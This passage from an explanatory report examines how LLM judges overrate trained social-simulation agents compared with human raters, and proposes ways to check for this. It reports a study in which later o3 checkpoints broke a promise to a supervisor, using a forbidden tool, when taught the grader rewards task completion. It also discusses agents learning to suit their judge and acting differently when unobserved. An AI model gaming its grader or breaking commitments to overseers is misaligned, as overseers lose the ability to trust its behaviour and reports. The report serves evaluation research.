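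The leniency grew on some criteria but shrank on believability, where GPT-4's scores were 3.00 points above people's before training and 1.91 above afterward. Averaged over all seven criteria, the difference barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85, so a researcher who checked only the overall score would have concluded that the judge was as accurate as before.

### Later tests with trained agents

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to produce replies that earn a higher reward. GPT-4o rated how much each line had contributed to the outcome of a conversation, and a second model learned to predict those ratings and supplied the reward. GPT-4o was also the final judge. In the table, the second agent's reward covered only its goal, while the third agent's also covered the relationship and the knowledge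 it gained.

| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Reward for three criteria | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent didn't just exploit the judge. The improvement held with five different judges and five different partners, and human scores rose too, which is good evidence that some of the improvement is real. But from the first agent to the last, human scores rose by 0.48, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.97. Between the second and third agents, human scores rose by only 0.09, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.60. GPT-4o's scores therefore exceeded human scores by the most for the best agent, even though the correlation between the two was also highest for that agent.

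Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *SocialRL*. Their reward model wrote two to four yes/no criteria for each of six qualities at every turn and checked the agent's reply against them. In a human check of 100 dialogues, the automatic scores for whole conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. Training on rubric scores therefore doesn't always lead to a weak correlation. But the check doesn't compare average scores, so it can't rule out the kind of overrating seen in Yu and colleagues' figures.

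*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) scored newly trained agents with GPT-4o and cited the original 2023 validation as justification. That validation tested an earlier judge, GPT-4, on agents that had not been trained for these role-plays. Two other judges also preferred the new agent, but the paper notes that they had not been checked against human raters in this setting. Their agreement is evidence against a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but not against a bias that all three judges share.

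### When training makes an agent more sensitive to its grader

An agent can also change its behaviour based on what it has learned about how it will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish.

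| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, so comparing their behaviour shows how much the grader's supposed preferences affected it. The late version followed the grader far more closely than the early one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, but little change when they set two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, against each other.

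This experiment measured what the models did and didn't compare a judge's transcript scores with human scores, so it doesn't show that LLM judges score transcripts less accurately as training continues. It also covers a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a counselling simulation or in a released model.

It matters for simulations because a correctly scored transcript can still be a poor guide to how an agent behaves elsewhere. If the late version kept its promise in a test because it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a judge and a person would both correctly score it as honest. Their agreement wouldn't show whether it would keep a promise when nobody was grading it. More human labels on the same test wouldn't show this either, so developers would also need to study how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

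### Checking a newly trained agent

Human labels can show whether a judge has started to overrate an agent, but only if they come from the new agent's transcripts. A correction based on the old agent may be too small. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 overrated the untrained model by 0.36 points. Subtracting that from GPT-4's score for the trained model would give 5.35, still more than a point above the human score of 4.29.

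Researchers can check the judge fairly by having the same people score transcripts from the old and new agents on the same scenarios, without knowing which agent produced which transcript. This reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the raters' standards for a change in the judge's accuracy. The researchers can then compare how far the judge's average is above or below the human average for each agent and criterion. They would have missed the problem in Yu and colleagues' results if they had looked only at correlation, and in *SOTOPIA-π* if they had looked only at an overall average.

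The sample needs to include more conversations than most of these studies used. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human score for a conversation has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. With 28 conversations per agent, the 95 per cent margin of error on a change in the judge's leniency is about 1 point, roughly the size of the change in *SOTOPIA-π*. With 100 per agent, the margin is a little over half a point.

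Developers can't collect that many human scores at every stage of training, but a second judge can help them decide when to collect them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored an agent every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one from another model family. A constant bias, such as always scoring half a point too high, can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, so such a split suggests that the agent is learning to suit the training judge. The absence of a split is less informative, because both judges may reward the same mistake.

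Published benchmarks have the same problem when a developer trains an agent on scores from the benchmark's judge. That agent's score isn't directly comparable with that of an agent that never trained on them, even if the rubric, scenarios and judge are identical. Benchmark reports should state whether each agent trained on the judge's scores, and include a human check of those that did.
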